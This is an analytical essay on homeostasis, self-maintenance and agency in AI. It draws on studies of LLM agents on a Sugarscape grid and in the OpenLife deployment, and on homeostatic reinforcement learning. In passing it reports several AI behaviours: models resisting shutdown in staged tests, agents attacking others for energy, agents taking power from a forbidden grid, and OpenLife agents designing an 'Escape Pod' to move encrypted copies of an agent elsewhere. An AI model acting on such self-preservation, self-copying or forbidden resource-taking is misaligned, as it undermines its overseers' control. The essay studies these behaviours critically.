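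### Testing for a role

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, criticise similar research on whether AI systems scheme against their developers. They compare it to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, which relied on striking anecdotes and lacked good control conditions. In their view, some results seem alarming mainly because of the story told about them. A model that wavers between finishing a task and shutting down is following two conflicting instructions, and it might waver just as much over a choice unrelated to shutdown, such as which of two desserts to pick.

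Their criticism suggests a better control for the Sugarscape study than the sentence about a game. The control would keep the grid, the choices and the amount each action uses the same, but call energy "points" and have an agent with no points "leave the grid". If GPT-4o took another agent's last points as often as it took its last energy, the talk of death would not explain its attacks. If it rarely took the last points, the original attacks would look more like part of a story.

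A model can play a role and still be a controller. If an actor playing a caretaker adjusts the theatre's real boiler whenever the stage gets cold, the stage stays warm whether or not the actor cares about the temperature. Similarly, a model playing a hungry agent may find food and keep the agent's energy up. Its goal can come from the prompt and still be a set-point, just as a thermostat's set-point is chosen by someone else. But if rewording the prompt is enough to make an agent stop maintaining its energy, that is a reason to doubt that the model had a survival instinct before it was prompted.

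Shanahan and colleagues warn that a model with access to email or a bank account could do as much damage by role-playing a survival instinct as a person in real danger could. Researchers have reported models resisting shutdown in staged tests. But in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rate the evidence for self-preservation as only "weakly plausible", meaning that it points that way but has significant validity problems.

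There is little evidence on how reinforcement learning affects any of this. Shanahan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ethan Perez and others in which some forms of RLHF made models more likely to say that they wanted to preserve themselves. Migliarini and colleagues found a difference in the other direction between two versions of Qwen3-30B with the same base. The instruction-tuned version showed the bias they measured in 76.6 per cent of scenarios, and the version trained to reason with reinforcement learning showed it in 33.2 per cent. But when they switched off reasoning in the smaller Qwen3-8B without changing its weights, its rate rose from 41.6 to 85.6 per cent. The difference between the larger models may therefore come from reasoning before answering, and not from a change in their preferences due to reinforcement learning.

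### OpenLife: agents that have to pay for their computing

Running a language model costs money, so an agent on the internet can run short of real money rather than points on a grid. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) deployed six agents that used versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Gemma. The team included Masumori and Ikegami, who had run the Sugarscape study. The agents had no assigned task, but they could use online services, write and run code, publish their work and talk to people and one another. Each call to a model reduced an agent's budget, and the researchers counted an agent as dead when its budget ran out.

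The language model keeps no memory between sessions. Each time an agent wakes, OpenLife gives the model text files that describe who the agent is and how it should act, and the agent can rewrite those files. Other programs record its experiences, look for connections among them and suggest changes. The agents wake on a schedule, at first every five minutes. One agent spent most of its daily budget waking during the night only to go back to sleep. Its logs show that it noticed the repeated waking, but the researchers, not the agent, lengthened the interval. They later let the agents choose their own.

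The deployment began with a balance of $600, which was meant to fund the agents until it ran out. No agent earned enough to keep going, so from 9 May the researchers provided an allowance of $15 a day. An agent called sami later put a short book of its essays on sale. On Day 85, in mid-June, a stranger bought a copy for $5, the first money any of the agents had earned on its own.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) gives a condition for an agent that supports itself:

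E[R] ≥ C

Here E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, and C is its running cost over the same period, including model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Covering $15 a day would require selling three such books every day. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that OpenLife fell far short of this.

The agents became more active without prompting. The researchers called a message on the chat service Discord spontaneous if nobody had sent one in the previous 15 minutes. At first most messages were replies, but later most were spontaneous. But the increase came after the researchers changed the agents' instructions in late April. The software underlying OpenLife had described each agent as a personal assistant with no independent goals, told it not to pursue "self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking", and encouraged it to stay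 silent unless someone addressed it. The researchers removed these instructions and described the agents as "artificial life, living in the real world". They also replaced the labels "Assistant" and "User" with "Self" and "Other" in the transcripts that the agents read.

An agent will probably talk more once it no longer has instructions to stay quiet, and it will probably write about living if it is told that it is alive. Masumori and colleagues say they can't separate these effects from behaviour that emerged on its own. The agents could also learn about the experiment from the internet or from the people they talked to, and several discussed it. The role-play explanation is therefore at least as strong here as in the Sugarscape study, where the agents were never told that they were alive.

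Total activity fell after the allowance began, but a daily spending limit also limits how many calls an agent can make, so activity would have fallen even if the agents had ignored their budgets. The drop therefore doesn't show that the agents were thrifty, though Masumori and colleagues do report agents saving, waiting and changing strategy as money ran low. To measure this, they could cut some agents' budgets without warning and compare how those agents used their remaining money with the behaviour of agents whose budgets stayed the same.

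### Solving a problem and finding one

Masumori and colleagues found that a model that is good at solving assigned problems is much weaker at finding and solving the problems it must solve to keep running. An assigned task specifies what to produce and often how to check it. An agent that needs money has to notice that its balance is falling, decide what it could sell, find a buyer and stick to the plan over many sessions. The OpenLife agents wrote essays, composed more than a thousand pieces of music and built websites, but hardly any of this work brought in money.

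One might expect this from how developers train models. Models earn verifiable rewards by solving problems that someone else has chosen, and the usual training doesn't reward them for keeping an account in credit. Masumori and colleagues suggest adding an upper layer that sets goals and turns them into concrete tasks for the model. If that worked, it would suggest that the model already had most of the abilities it needed but lacked a way to turn a falling balance into a task.

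Masumori and colleagues also attribute the agents' low earnings to outside obstacles. Websites require phone numbers and use puzzles to block programs, and agents have few legitimate ways to get paid. A capable person under the same restrictions might not have earned much either. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by telling a second group of agents, with the same accounts and tools, to earn $15 a day. If they earned far more than the agents left to themselves, the weakness would be in identifying the problem without being told. If they also earned almost nothing, the restrictions on the internet would be the more likely obstacle.

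### Who refills the supply

In the Sugarscape study, an agent's energy is a number that a program stores and describes in the prompt. When the number runs out, the program stops calling the model for that agent, so the agent can no longer act. This happens only because the program has a rule for it. The researchers could have let agents with no energy carry on, and the computer would have run just as well, whereas a cow that runs out of energy dies without anybody enforcing a rule.

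Money in OpenLife is closer to a real requirement for running, because somebody has to pay for the model calls. But the agents' balance did not determine whether they kept running, because the researchers paid when the agents failed to earn enough. *Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that an agent with plenty of money can still stop working if someone shuts down the machine that hosts it. An agent that controlled only its balance would still face that risk.

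The OpenLife agents designed a procedure, which they called Escape Pod, for moving an encrypted copy of an agent elsewhere once the other agents had agreed that its host was dead. This procedure is aimed more directly at keeping an agent running than earning money is. But people still created the accounts, repaired failures and supplied the budget, and they could halt any agent at any time.

Sugarscape agents could restore their own energy by walking to food, and in ordinary conditions the models did this well. The OpenLife agents restored almost none of their own budget, and the experimenters kept it from staying empty.

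Neither study changed the models' weights. Sugarscape agents carried forward only short notes from their last three steps. OpenLife agents could learn more, but they stored what they learned in text, and Masumori and colleagues deliberately avoided a numerical reward. An agent might therefore write itself a rule about saving money and follow it the next day without any change to its network. In contrast, when a learner is trained with rewards for keeping its own variables in bounds, running low can change the network itself.

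## Learners rewarded for keeping their own variables in bounds

A hungry rat will work hard for food that it ignores after a large meal. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not explain this, because the designer fixes the value of each outcome in advance. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose calculating the reward from the state of the body instead.

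They describe the body as a list of levels H = (h₁, …, h_N), such as blood glucose and temperature, each with a set-point hᵢ\*. The drive D measures how far the body is from its set-points:

D(H) = ( Σᵢ |hᵢ\* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

An outcome that changes the levels by K earns a reward equal to the drive it removes:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

The constants n and m determine how the drive grows with distance from the set-point. For one variable with n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of that distance. Suppose the set-point is 100 and a meal adds 10 units.

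| Level before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Homeostatic reward | Task reward of 10 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,600 | 900 | 700 | 100 |
| 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 | 100 |

The task reward always favours another meal. The homeostatic reward favours eating up to 100 and then stopping.

The formula also produces some familiar animal behaviour. At level 60, a guaranteed meal of 10 units earns a reward of 700, while a coin toss between 20 units and nothing earns 600 on average, so the learner avoids the gamble. If the learner is also 40 units short of water, the same meal earns only about 427, because thirst now makes up much of the drive. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), a review of the framework, cites animal experiments that show this competition between needs.

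Keramati and Gutkin add that the drive can be treated as surprise, −ln p(H), where p(H) is the probability of finding the body in state H. If that probability follows a bell curve centred on 100, surprise grows with the squared distance from 100, as in the table. The centre of the curve is then a set-point that acts as a prediction, which is Seth's idea. A level of 60 is improbable under the curve. The learner removes the surprise by eating rather than by moving the curve.

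### Starving first and eating later

A learner that maximises its total reward could in principle let its body run down and collect a large reward for restoring it. Keramati and Gutkin show that discounting prevents this. If a reward t steps away counts γᵗ as much as an immediate one, the discounted rewards over an unlimited future add up to

Σ γᵗ rₜ = D(H₀) − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ D(Hₜ₊₁)

The learner can't change its starting drive D(H₀), so when γ is below 1, it maximizes its reward by minimizing the discounted sum of later drives.

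Suppose one learner's variable goes straight from 60 to 100 and stays there, while another's falls to 20 before rising to 100. The first learner gets a total reward of 1,600. The second loses 4,800 and then gains 6,400, which also comes to 1,600 without discounting. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the later gain is worth 5,760, so the second learner's total is 960.

Discounted reward also favours acting before a variable leaves its set-point. Keramati and Gutkin illustrate this with an experiment in which animals received a cue before a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop faded over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, evidently because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

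A simulated learner did the same. At the cue, it could start a warming response or do nothing, and its reward was the total discounted reduction in drive over the next 24 hours. It learned to start the warming response, which overshot when the ethanol did not arrive.

Like Conant and Ashby's cow, the learner uses a forecast to hold its temperature steady, but it had to learn that forecast. When the ethanol stops, the forecast changes. In the animals, the warming response weakened over four days without ethanol, while the target remained normal temperature.

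### An appetite for two nutrients

Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, simulated a four-legged animal. A neural network set the forces on its eight joints every 0.05 seconds. The animal had two invented nutrients, red and blue, each with a set-point of zero. In the basic version, both levels fell steadily, and eating a ball of food raised the matching nutrient's level by 0.1. The network could sense both levels, the position of the body and the distance to nearby food.

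If either level went below −1 or above 1, the animal "died" and the episode ended. An animal that started at the set-point and never ate would last about five and a half minutes, while an episode could last 50 minutes.

The reward was 100 times the reduction in squared distance from the set-points, minus small penalties for tilting the body and using force. Yoshida and colleagues added these penalties to make training easier, so their description of homeostasis as the sole objective in this line of work is only approximately true here. The reward included no term for walking or approaching food. The 2025 review describes whole-body movement in such simulations as a side effect of regulating the internal state, since the animal has to move to eat.

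Yoshida (2018) trained agents with a single internal reward, and they learned to eat food and avoid poison. The preprint *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* reports that homeostatic learners in the survival game Crafter foraged, collected water, attacked enemies and built shelters. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (2021) compared several reward formulas and found that rewarding the change in drive worked best.

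The 2024 study mainly examined what the animal would eat over a long period if its only food had the wrong balance of nutrients. For example, an animal might need 100 units each of red and blue, but its food always contains twice as much red as blue, so it cannot get exactly the right amount of both. Biologists have found that animals settle this conflict in different ways.

| Rule | Red eaten | Blue eaten |
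|---|---|---|
| Get as close as possible to both targets | 120 | 60 |
| Make the excess equal the shortfall | 133 | 67 |
| Ignore red and meet the target for blue | 200 | 100 |

Yoshida and colleagues reproduced all three patterns with the same reward function by changing only the animal's metabolism. To produce the second, they let an excess of one nutrient make up for a shortage of the other. To produce the third, they made the body discard any change in red, which they acknowledge is mathematically the same as ignoring red's distance from its set-point, so that pattern was largely built in. Even so, the results show that behaviour depends on the body as well as the homeostatic reward, because the same reward led to different diets in different bodies.

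### Speaking to stay in repair

In an August 2026 study, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, extended the framework to an agent whose survival depends on what it says. The agent starts with 350 units of health, which can only fall. In each round a simulated partner makes a request, worded either politely or as a transaction. The agent then does one of four things:

- It refuses silently, at no cost.
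- It refuses but appeals for protection, at a cost of 0.25 units.
- It answers and appeals for protection, at a cost of 1.75.
- It answers and proposes protection as a fair exchange, also at a cost of 1.75.

At full health, the agent takes about 4 more units of damage in an unprotected round, and damage of every kind grows as health falls. If the partner agrees to protect the agent, it takes no environmental damage that round. Answering is therefore worthwhile when it has more than about a 44 per cent chance of winning protection.

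The agent learns how likely each act is to win protection, given the wording and the partner. It does not learn a language, because one fixed program turns the chosen act into text and another represents the style of the request. The agent usually picks the act that gives it the longest expected life. Its learned estimates are epistemic predictions, because it revises them when a partner responds differently. It uses the reward formula to compare possible acts. The set-point is full health, which the agent cannot regain once lost.

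Chen and Chen trained some agents with partners who tended to protect them when they answered a polite request with an appeal and a transactional request with an exchange. Other agents had partners with the opposite tendencies. After 60 rounds, each group favoured the answers that worked with its own partners, by a margin of 0.16 to 0.19, where 0 means no preference. Agents whose partners had no such tendencies developed no clear preference.

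The agents lived about 1.5 rounds (5 to 6 per cent) longer when they used the wording and the partner's identity than when a modified policy ignored both. Their own health had only a small effect on what they said. When Chen and Chen cut an agent's expected remaining life from 50 rounds to 1 without changing anything else, the agent moved only about 5 per cent of its probability to different acts.

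In their final experiment, Chen and Chen continued each of 400 trained agents in three ways. In one version, damage accumulated until the agent died. In another, the program restored the agent's health after every round, and in the third, its health never changed. The agents in the last two versions maximised an outside score, which gave 4 points for protection minus a penalty for the act.

Choosing the right kind of answer raised the chance of protection by about 30 percentage points in every version, but it left the agent healthier at the start of the next round only in the mortal version. Chen and Chen take this as evidence of what lasting consequences contribute. However, the result follows from the design, since a program that restores health every round erases any difference in health before the next one.

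The outside score is more informative. With health no longer at stake, the agents in the restored version still favoured the right answers by 0.20 to 0.22. Before the experimenters changed the objective, the agents had already learned which answers worked, so this doesn't show that they would have learned equally well from the score alone. But the learning rule uses only how often each act won protection, not health.

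### Asking a language model to hold a level

A homeostatic objective is bounded because there is a best level, and going past it makes things worse. An objective that gives a reward of 10 for every unit is unbounded. The usual verifiable reward falls between the two, because a right answer gets 1 and can't get more, but there is no level for the model to overshoot.

A prompt can also give a language model a bounded objective. In *BioBlue* (2025), Pihlakas and colleagues tested whether models can keep a variable at a requested level over many steps. They report that models often did so for a while and then drifted toward unbounded maximising, usually without recovering. The Qwen agents behaved similarly when they kept taking power from the forbidden grid despite already having enough, although nobody had given them a level at which to stop.

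Training on rewards that favour more of something could explain the drift, but so could imitation. If a model's input contains a long list of its own decisions to consume, another such decision may be the most likely continuation. Running the test on base models, and on tuned models with the earlier decisions hidden, would help separate these explanations. The 2025 models are well behind current ones, so the failure rate may have changed.

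Even a model that holds the level might only be repeating a sequence of actions that happens to work. An experimenter could check for this by changing the level without warning, as with the Sugarscape agents that settled down.

### What would make a variable the learner's own

Yoshida and colleagues trained their simulated animal with PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT. PPO adjusts the network in the same way whether the reward comes from a nutrient level or from a model of human preferences. According to the 2025 review, many reinforcement-learning algorithms can use the homeostatic reward. The review also advises treating the terms "internal" and "external" with caution, because the boundary between an agent and its environment is often hard to draw.

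The formula works equally well for variables outside the body. The review mentions a proposal that people's financial goals serve as set-points, and a developer could use the same formula to reward an agent for keeping a budget like OpenLife's at $600. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) trained agents to maintain their own well-being and tested ways of sharing internal states between partners. In one arrangement, the partner's state directly affects the agent's own, and the designer chooses how much effect a partner's hunger has.

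Even if we can't tell from the algorithm whether a variable belongs to the learner, we might be able to tell from what happens when the learner fails. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) distinguish ordinary terminal states, after which a program resets the agent and its environment, from states in which the agent can no longer act and nothing outside it resets it. They call an agent mortal only if it faces the second kind.

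By this standard, Yoshida and colleagues' learner is not mortal. When an animal starves, the program starts another episode with new nutrient levels and the same network, which can learn from the failure. The reward includes no separate penalty for death, so the animal only loses the chance to earn back the reward it lost as its nutrients ran down.

Chen and Chen's agents come closer, because nothing restores their health in the mortal version. But the experimenters saved a copy of each agent and ran several futures from it, so they could have brought back any agent that died. Chen and Chen describe the irreversible death as a feature of the simulation rather than the physical vulnerability of a living body.

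Another test is whether the designer could replace the variable without changing how the learner works. If Yoshida and colleagues renamed the red nutrient as fuel in a distant generator but kept every number and rule the same, the network would train in exactly the same way. Chen and Chen's outside score is a partial version of this swap, and the agents still chose their words in much the same way.

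Replacing a learner's own variable with an external one is harder if the variable affects how the learner senses, learns or acts. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe a simulated agent that needs a resource to keep its eyesight sharp. In *Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022), the handwritten digits that a network learns to recognise can raise or lower its learning rate. Replacing that rate with the fuel level of a distant generator would remove the effect on learning, unless the designer also connected the generator to the network.

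A variable can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A robot's battery powers the computer that controls the robot, so the robot stops when the battery is empty without anyone writing a rule for it, and an arbitrary number could not take the battery's place. But someone can recharge the robot, and the same network will resume running.

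## Is keeping oneself in existence a different kind of control?

A robot with an empty battery stands still until somebody recharges it. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas observed that a feedback mechanism exists whether it is running or at rest, while an organism cannot rest in that way. Seth quotes his conclusion: "The organism has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence".

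If Jonas is right, an animal that keeps its blood sugar up is doing a different kind of thing from a coding agent that keeps a program working, even if both are controllers. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An organism lasts only as long as its own activity keeps certain variables, such as its temperature, within bounds.
2. If that activity fails, the regulator stops existing.
3. The organism's existence therefore settles what counts as success or failure for it, and nobody has to choose a standard.
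4. For a task, somebody does choose the standard, and could choose another without changing what the system is.
5. So keeping oneself in existence differs in kind from performing a task.

A human body's temperature set-point can be wrong whatever anyone wants, because the body's survival depends on it. A body that held itself at 45°C would soon die, and its temperature control would die with it. A thermostat set to 45°C would heat the room to that temperature without damaging itself, so its set-point is wrong only if somebody wanted a different temperature.

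The easiest step to doubt is the one from ceasing to exist to failing. A candle flame also keeps itself going, because its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it. Yet few people would say the flame has failed at anything when a draught blows it out.

*Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (Ezequiel Di Paolo, 2005) addresses a related gap. Survival is all or nothing, so by itself it can't make one living state better than another. Di Paolo therefore added a requirement he called adaptivity, which means that the system must detect when it is drifting toward the limits of what it can survive and turn back before it reaches them. A bacterium swimming toward sugar does this, unlike a flame. Living regulation then includes ordinary control, and any difference in kind has to come from the controller protecting itself.

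### Systems that make themselves

Seth's account of life relies on autopoiesis, or self-production, a concept he takes from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. A cell continually rebuilds its own components through a network of chemical reactions, and the same network maintains the boundary between the cell and its surroundings. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it produces cars rather than its own components.

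Seth allows that a robot could have real needs for energy and for an undamaged body. It could then regulate its own essential variables, the ones its running depends on, but it would still lack autopoiesis, because it would not produce itself. The argument for a difference in kind therefore has a weaker version, which requires only this regulation, and a stronger version, which requires self-production.

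Seth also uses Karl Friston's free energy principle to connect self-production with prediction. On this theory, an organism predicts that it will be in states it can survive, and it stays in existence by making those predictions come true. Seth acknowledges that researchers still dispute the principle's larger claims and its relation to autopoiesis, so the argument is safer if it doesn't rely on either.

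Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde turned the general idea into three conditions for agency in 2009. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply them to language models:

- *Individuality*: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
- *Normativity*: what it needs in order to continue determines what is good or bad for it.
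- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system itself, guided by those norms, regulates its exchanges with its surroundings.

A bacterium meets all three conditions. Its metabolism makes its parts and its membrane, so sugar is good for it and some other chemicals are poisonous, and it swims toward the sugar. The last condition rules out cases like a nurse looking after a hospital patient, where what happens is good for the patient by his own norms but he isn't the one doing it.

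Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail the first two conditions and only partly meet the third. They find it hard even to identify the individual. It could be the text being processed, the network's fixed operations, or the hardware, which works the same way whether or not it is running a model. Developers supply the loss function, and nothing a model does puts its own existence at risk. A prompt usually starts the model's activity, but Barandiaran and Almendros grant that a model whose outputs feed back into its input can shape some of what it does next, especially when it has tools and memory.

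They also explain why models can seem purposeful without having purposes. The training text is full of people pursuing goals, and later training keeps the output within limits that people accept. On this view, reinforcement learning makes a model's output fit human purposes better, but it doesn't give the model a purpose of its own.

Some of their evidence now looks weak. They write that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless somebody prompts it, but the reasoning models that Cheng and colleagues studied often rechecked an answer unprompted, and did so more when their confidence was low. Rechecking still doesn't meet the normativity condition, because a wrong answer to a mathematics problem leaves the model running as well as before, so the standard behind the recheck isn't the model's survival.

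### The same equations for any variable

The mathematics of regulation suggests that keeping oneself in existence is not a different kind of control. Conant and Ashby's theorem applies to any outcome that a regulator holds steady, and the drive-reduction formula works as well for a budget as for blood sugar.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that survival has a distinctive form. An organism dies if its variables pass certain limits, so a need is a constraint to satisfy rather than an amount to maximise. They show that some goals with constraints cannot be expressed as a single reward that the agent maximises on average.

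Suppose an animal can forage beside its burrow, where it safely finds 4 units of food a day, or in the open, where it finds 10 units but has a 10 per cent risk of death. If it has to keep its average risk to 5 per cent, its best strategy is to toss a coin each morning to decide where to forage, which gives it an average of 7 units a day.

If we replace the limit with a penalty of 0.6 units of food for each percentage point of risk, the burrow and the open ground both score 4, and so does every mixture of the two. With a higher penalty, the animal should always stay by the burrow, and with a lower one it should always go into the open. Whatever the penalty, the coin toss never scores better than both of the other plans, because a mixture's score is the average of its parts' scores.

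So the mathematics of staying alive involves more than maximising a reward. But constraints can also apply to tasks that have nothing to do with survival. A delivery company could ask for as many deliveries as possible while keeping the risk of hitting a pedestrian below a limit, and the same difficulty would arise. Maximising something is different from staying within limits, but both self-maintenance and assigned tasks can take either form.

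Someone who agrees with Jonas can accept all of this, because his claim was about what happens when regulation fails, and the equations leave that out. Seth makes a similar point about simulation when he says that nothing gets wet in a computer that forecasts the weather. Yoshida's simulated animal and a real one could regulate their nutrients by the same equation, but only the real one is gone for good when it starves.

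### Could a machine have it too?

In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner calls many of the properties Seth discusses "only contingently unique" to living systems, meaning that engineers could build them into machines. Some AI systems already use active inference, for example, and some experimental chips compute with continuous physical processes. If self-maintenance gave organisms an evolutionary advantage, it might also be useful in machines.

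Kleiner sees a dilemma for anyone who explains consciousness by life. If they define life by a specific property, a machine may soon have that property, and they will have to call the machine alive. Otherwise they can only define life by whatever machines happen to lack at the time. Anyone who says that only organisms have standards of their own faces the same dilemma.

*On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a blog post about the debate, reports that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes further in his own reply, claiming that a robot could be autopoietic and that desktop computers arguably already are. Calling desktops autopoietic seems to stretch the term, since they don't manufacture their own chips. But a robot that replaced all its worn parts with parts it had made from raw materials would be a serious candidate.

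Kleiner proposes defending biological naturalism by defining it as the view that no single formal description captures what all conscious organisms have in common. Barandiaran and Almendros can't easily use this defense, because their three conditions are already a general description, and an engineer could try to build something that meets them. But they may not need it. Seth, too, says that living systems need not be made of carbon. The more defensible position is that self-maintenance may be a special kind of control that a machine could in principle have, though today's language models would still lack it.

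### Whose standard is it?

Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish between evaluating one's own behaviour and supplying the criteria for doing so. In their view, a classifier trained on labelled pictures does neither, since someone else's labels determine whether it is right. A thermostat continually registers how far the temperature is from its target, but somebody else set the target. A reinforcement learner goes further by judging a whole course of action by its consequences, including delayed ones, though its reward function still comes from outside.

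Rafiee and Sutton also discuss learners that earn reward for getting better at predicting or controlling their surroundings. These learners depend less on external goals, but Rafiee and Sutton hold that no artificial system yet has standards that arise from its own organisation. They group language models with the classifier, saying that such models can't evaluate their own outputs without an outside signal. This claim seems too strong for reasoning models, whose internal activity carries information about whether an answer will be right.

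In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Patrick Butlin argues that a system can be an agent without maintaining itself. He claims that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those that search ahead using a model of their environment can reasonably be said to act for reasons. On such an account, a program that learns to win at chess can have winning as its goal, even though losing does not damage it.

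The usual reply is that the program's goal is borrowed from its designer. Seth similarly contrasts the goals of organisms, which typically arise from within, with the goals people impose on AI agents. But "borrowed" could refer to where a goal came from or to what keeps it in place now.

Organisms did not choose their standards either. Hamidi and Deacon point out that homeostatic theories explain rewards by set-points, then attribute the set-points to evolution. Many of a person's goals come from parents and teachers, but we don't usually conclude that those goals belong to someone else.

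The reward function has no further effect once training ends. If the agent still pursues a goal, its weights keep that goal in place. The developers can't remove it just by changing their minds, any more than breeders can remove a dog's urge to chase by deciding they no longer want it. The developers would have to retrain the model or alter it in some other way.

The best reply to Butlin is probably that a model can have goals even though its existence doesn't depend on whether they are good ones, as the example of the thermostat set to 45 degrees suggests. If a bug in the reward function gave points for wrong answers, training would produce a model that answered wrongly, and the network would run just as well. An animal born with a taste for poison would die of it. An organism's standards can therefore undermine its existence in a way that a model's usually can't. This difference is real,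 but it doesn't show that the model has no goals.

### Staying alive for a reason

An agent can also maintain itself as a means to another goal. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes instrumental goals as goals that nobody programmed into a system but that help it reach its programmed goals. Staying in operation is an obvious candidate, because an agent that has stopped can't finish its work.

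Suppose a robot recharges only so that it can deliver parcels. It should use the last of its power on the final delivery, even if that leaves it stranded, and it should stop recharging if the company cancels all its deliveries for good. By rewarding a second robot for charge, an engineer could build one that does not make that last trip and keeps its battery full even with nothing to deliver. The second robot would maintain itself as an end. But if either robot ran out of power, its body and software would still be there.

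Jonas was concerned with a more basic kind of self-maintenance, without which the system would not exist. A cell maintains itself in this way whether or not it has any further goal. However, his contrast with machines at rest is too sharp. Clinics freeze human embryos, which stops their metabolism, and thaw them years later. The embryos exist in the meantime, much as the robot did. A defender of Jonas can say that an embryo's own earlier activity built most of the structure that survives freezing, whereas a factory built the robot. The argument then depends on self-production rather than the inability to pause.

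Lu and colleagues' results with Qwen3-8B suggest that some apparent self-preservation in language models may also be a means of completing a task. Self-preservation of this kind can still be harmful, since an agent might resist shutdown just to finish a report.

If a developer deletes every model that scores below 80 per cent on a test, a model's score resembles an essential variable in that the model's existence depends on it. But the developer could lower the limit to 70 tomorrow, and a model that scores 81 runs as well as one that scores 99. A model also normally has no access to its score while it runs. If the developer only retires weak models and keeps their weights on a disk, those models are more like the robot in the corridor.

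A harder case is a model that does see its score and works to keep it above 80. It would be regulating something its existence depends on, though only through the developer's reaction. We can't dismiss it for depending on someone else, because a newborn baby also stays alive through other people's reactions to its crying. The relevant difference is that the baby's body uses milk to grow and repair itself, while the model's work does nothing to produce or repair the model. The weaker version of the argument requires only that a system control the variables its running depends on, so it would have to include this model. Excluding the model requires the stronger version, which makes self-production a condition.

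Pacific salmon are a problem for the view that keeping oneself in existence is a different kind of control. They stop feeding on their way upriver and die soon after spawning, so if survival were the standard for everything an organism does, spawning would be a mistake. Hamidi and Deacon avoid this result by describing an organism's final goal as surviving long enough to replicate. That fits the salmon, but the standard then concerns its offspring as well as itself, and it comes from the evolution of the species. Defenders of the view can still say that the salmon's metabolism keeps it in existence, but not that everything it does is for the sake of staying alive.

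A person who gives their life for a cause raises the same problem, and evolution doesn't obviously solve it. Barandiaran and Almendros allow for norms that don't come from metabolism. In their account, a person is also a network of habits that sustains itself through action, and this network forms an identity with its own norms. One of them gives the example of identifying as a philosopher and struggling to write a good paper. Someone might similarly die for a cause because abandoning it would betray who they are.

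But death ends a person's habits along with their metabolism, so the sacrifice doesn't maintain the person's identity, even if it is true to it. So some of the standards that people regard as most their own can't be explained by what they need to continue to exist. If so, a system's lack of self-maintenance can't by itself prove that its goals are not its own.

Norms based on habit also make it harder to exclude machines. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that an ordinary language model keeps no internal trace of what it has processed, and they compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and depends on notes. The OpenLife agents, however, could rewrite the files that described who they were, and those files guided what they did next. Reinforcement learning also strengthens a model's tendency to do what it has done, although an outside score determines which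 actions it strengthens. It is unclear whether either process is enough for an identity, partly because a habit fades without practice, while a file stays on the disk even if the agent does nothing.

### Control, agency and selfhood

Something can be a controller even if its existence doesn't depend on the variable it controls. A thermostat is one, and so would be a coding agent that kept a program working by whatever means were still available. Reinforcement learning could therefore turn a language model into a controller without giving it anything of its own to maintain. People who think keeping oneself in existence is a different kind of control have to concede this. But a coding agent can fail completely at its task and remain intact, while an animal that fails to regulate its temperature dies, and their opponents have to concede that difference.

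What this implies about agency depends partly on how one uses the word. Fourie describes the philosopher Christian List's account, in which an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. Firms and courts can be agents in this sense. People who accept List's account and people who accept the three conditions could agree on every fact about a coding agent and still disagree about whether to call it an agent.

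There may also be a practical difference, because a system whose standards come from its own needs should notice threats to itself that nobody has told it to look for. The OpenLife agents were poor at this. If the goal-setting layer that Masumori and colleagues suggest fixed the problem, self-maintenance would look like one more task that engineers can add. If the agents still missed new threats that simple organisms handle, we would have more reason to think that the distinction matters for behaviour.

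Seth thinks self-maintenance matters most for selfhood. *Being a beast machine* uses the brain's control of the body to explain why the feeling of being a body is stable over time and unlike the perception of an object. But Seth does not think control alone is enough for consciousness. He is drawn to the view that consciousness depends on living material, down to cells that maintain themselves, and cites research suggesting that neurons fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful chemicals. On this view, a robot could predict and regulate its internal state perfectly without being conscious. Reinforcement learning could then make a language model a better controller without bringing it closer to a felt self.

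Seth says that his case is not conclusive, and two replies quoted in the blog post identify a gap in it. The philosopher Matthias Michel points out that people keep breathing under general anaesthesia, and Fleming and Shea note that autopoiesis, or self-production, is found in organisms generally. Seth doesn't claim that every living thing is conscious, so he could hold that self-production is necessary for a felt self but not sufficient. But an anaesthetised patient's cells are still producing themselves, so something else has to explain why the patient feels nothing until the drug wears off. That other factor might not require life.
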